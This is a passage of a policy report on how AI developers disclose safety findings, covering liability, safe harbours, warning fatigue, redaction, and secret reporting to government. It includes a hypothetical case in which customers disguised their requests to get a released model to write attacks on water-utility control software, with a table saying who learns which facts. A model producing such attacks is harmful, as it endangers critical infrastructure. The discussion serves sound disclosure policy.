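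Publishing a review's limits beside its findings would be a better remedy than publishing less, which would not solve the problem because people often draw no conclusion from silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a public summary that covers the evaluators' scope, main findings, access, uncertainties and recommendations. A standard rating could help readers compare companies if the reviews were similar enough.

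### When findings become evidence

A developer that writes down a problem may create evidence for a future lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on the company's own publications. Developers could respond by investigating less or by keeping their doubts out of written reports.

Suppose a developer suspects that a model has a fault. If it does nothing, it faces a 20% chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million, for an expected cost of $100 million. If it investigates, it can fix the fault for $20 million, but its written findings will also show what it did wrong earlier, and it expects the resulting lawsuits to cost $120 million. Investigating therefore costs $140 million, so a company that cares only about money will not do it.

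A law that reduced the expected cost of lawsuits to $30 million would change the decision, because investigating would then cost $50 million. A rule that doubled the cost of an accident for any company that had not tested would also change it, because doing nothing would then cost $200 million. Lawmakers can protect companies that look for problems, penalise those that don't, or both.

A law against misleading the public is not enough to make companies candid about risks. It punishes a company that claims its testing is secure while hiding failures, but a company can comply by making few promises and keeping fewer records. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but only from its own ban on misleading statements. A truthful admission can still be used as evidence under another law, so the exemption doesn't remove companies' fear of making one.

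Kolt and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a rule protecting companies from liability arising from their safety reports. They would base it on similar rules in environmental and financial law, and combine it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling also wanted legal protection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that without it, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks.

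If the law barred all use of a company's report against it, the company could report a failure to escape responsibility, leaving victims without their best evidence. A narrower rule would only stop officials from using a prompt and honest report to punish the company that made it. Victims could still sue, and officials could still prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Under a similar rule in US aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to penalise them. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

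It is unknown whether lawsuits have made AI developers less candid. OpenAI published its detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in before California sued, so developers' next incident reports will be a better test. Charnock and colleagues accept that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining itself too closely. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because regulators could later use the written record against them.

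### Alarm and warning fatigue

Warnings can cause confusion, as they did in the first week of December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA called for a faster move to those standards because of different, undisclosed findings. It also joined two other government bodies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged, and a US official felt it necessary to tell reporters that "people don't need to hoard food."

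Secrecy about OpenAI's and Anthropic's cryptography research made the alarm over it worse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, which could take important systems offline. Publishing more detail might have calmed people if the weaknesses were minor, but it could also have frightened them more or helped an attacker.

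Warning fatigue is the opposite problem. If developers issued a warning whenever they saw a 1% chance of a serious incident, then on average 99 out of 100 warnings would not be followed by one, even if every estimate was correct. Readers might reasonably start to ignore them. No study appears to have measured this effect for AI disclosures, and the reaction in December was certainly not indifferent.

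Saying who needs to act, and how soon, should help. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, but told organisations that the existing deadlines, including 2030 for the most important systems, "aren't optional", so each group could respond to the part that applied to it.

### Ways to hold back less

A company can publish a summary and keep a fuller version confidential. Belfield suggests, for example, that it could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of five recognised security levels it has reached. This keeps useful details from attackers, but the public can rely on the summary only if someone compares it with the full version.

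Redactions should be narrow and follow a published policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee complete a form for every restriction, covering who could misuse the information, how much harm they could do, whether a smaller restriction would be enough, who can still see the material and when to reconsider. A public log would record the type of material withheld, the next review date and who approved the decision. Outsiders could challenge the restriction or the committee's independence. This is more demanding than the usual evaluator agreement, which lets the developer decide what to redact.

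Kolt and colleagues propose hiding the developer's name in incident summaries shared with competitors and outside experts, but not in those shared with government. Other companies could then learn from a failure without embarrassing the one that reported it. However, customers could not use the summaries to choose a safer company, and because there are so few frontier developers, readers might guess the name from the tests described.

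Delaying publication until there is a fix works well if a company can repair the flaw quickly. It works badly for a weapon recipe, which has no fix. Encryption flaws are difficult because organisations need years to replace their encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so an organisation that hears about a weakness late may already have lost some of its secrets.

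Developers can have trusted outside evaluators check evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but everyone who holds the evidence could leak it. If each of ten organisations has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is almost 10%.

### One finding, three audiences

These remedies work best together. Suppose a developer discovers that eleven customers, by disguising their requests, have made a released model write working attacks on control software that many water companies use. The developer can block these requests within a day, but the software's maker needs 60 days to fix the flaw that the attacks exploit.

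| Fact | Public | Regulator | Independent evaluator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard failed, for how long, and when staff first noticed | As soon as the developer has blocked the requests | Immediately | Immediately | People can judge the developer, and attackers learn little |
| Name of the control software | After the repair | Immediately | Immediately | Officials can warn water companies privately |
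| Attack code | Never | Only its technical specialists | Yes, on isolated computers | The evaluator can confirm the danger |
| Wording of the disguised requests | A general description, later | A general description | In full | The evaluator can test whether the block works |
| The eleven customers | The number only | Names, if there are signs of a crime | Logs without names | This protects innocent customers |
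| Training method behind the ability | No | If needed for an investigation | If needed to assess other models | It would mainly help competitors |

The software's maker also needs the attack code. The first public notice should give a date for the full account, so that journalists know when to ask for it. If one of the eleven customers appears to be preparing an attack, the 60-day wait may no longer be justified, because water companies that officials have failed to reach also need a warning.

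Nearly all the facts people need to hold a developer to account are safe to publish early. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that staff ignored an alert for three weeks. A developer that cites security as its reason for withholding such a fact is probably protecting itself.

### When only the government knows

Telling only the government reduces the risk of misuse and lets officials act before the public knows. VandeHei reports that AI companies began telling the NSA about their progress on encryption in the summer of 2026, and that this stayed secret for months. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused this research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering security clearances for the researchers and a first look at any important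 findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the government is right to decide who sees such research and when.

But secrecy prevents independent experts from correcting mistakes, because cryptographers who don't know the details have to work from hints. Soghoian understands that the people who do know them have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

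The public also can't judge whether officials are keeping a secret for its benefit. A weakness in encryption helps an agency that breaks codes but endangers everyone who relies on that encryption. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

Keeping risk information secret can also lead to secret rules. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves of the cooperation over encryption. Still, voters can't tell whether the administration's decisions about the models were too strict or too lenient, and a developer can't learn from a competitor's rejected model.

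Officials may not receive the full story either. Stelling and colleagues describe one safety framework in which the developer only "aims" to tell the government about a serious unmitigated risk and decides for itself what to include. If neither side publishes anything, outsiders cannot know whether the government was warned. Without revealing the contents of any findings, a government could at least publish how many it has received, how long it has kept each one secret, and when it will next review whether to release it.
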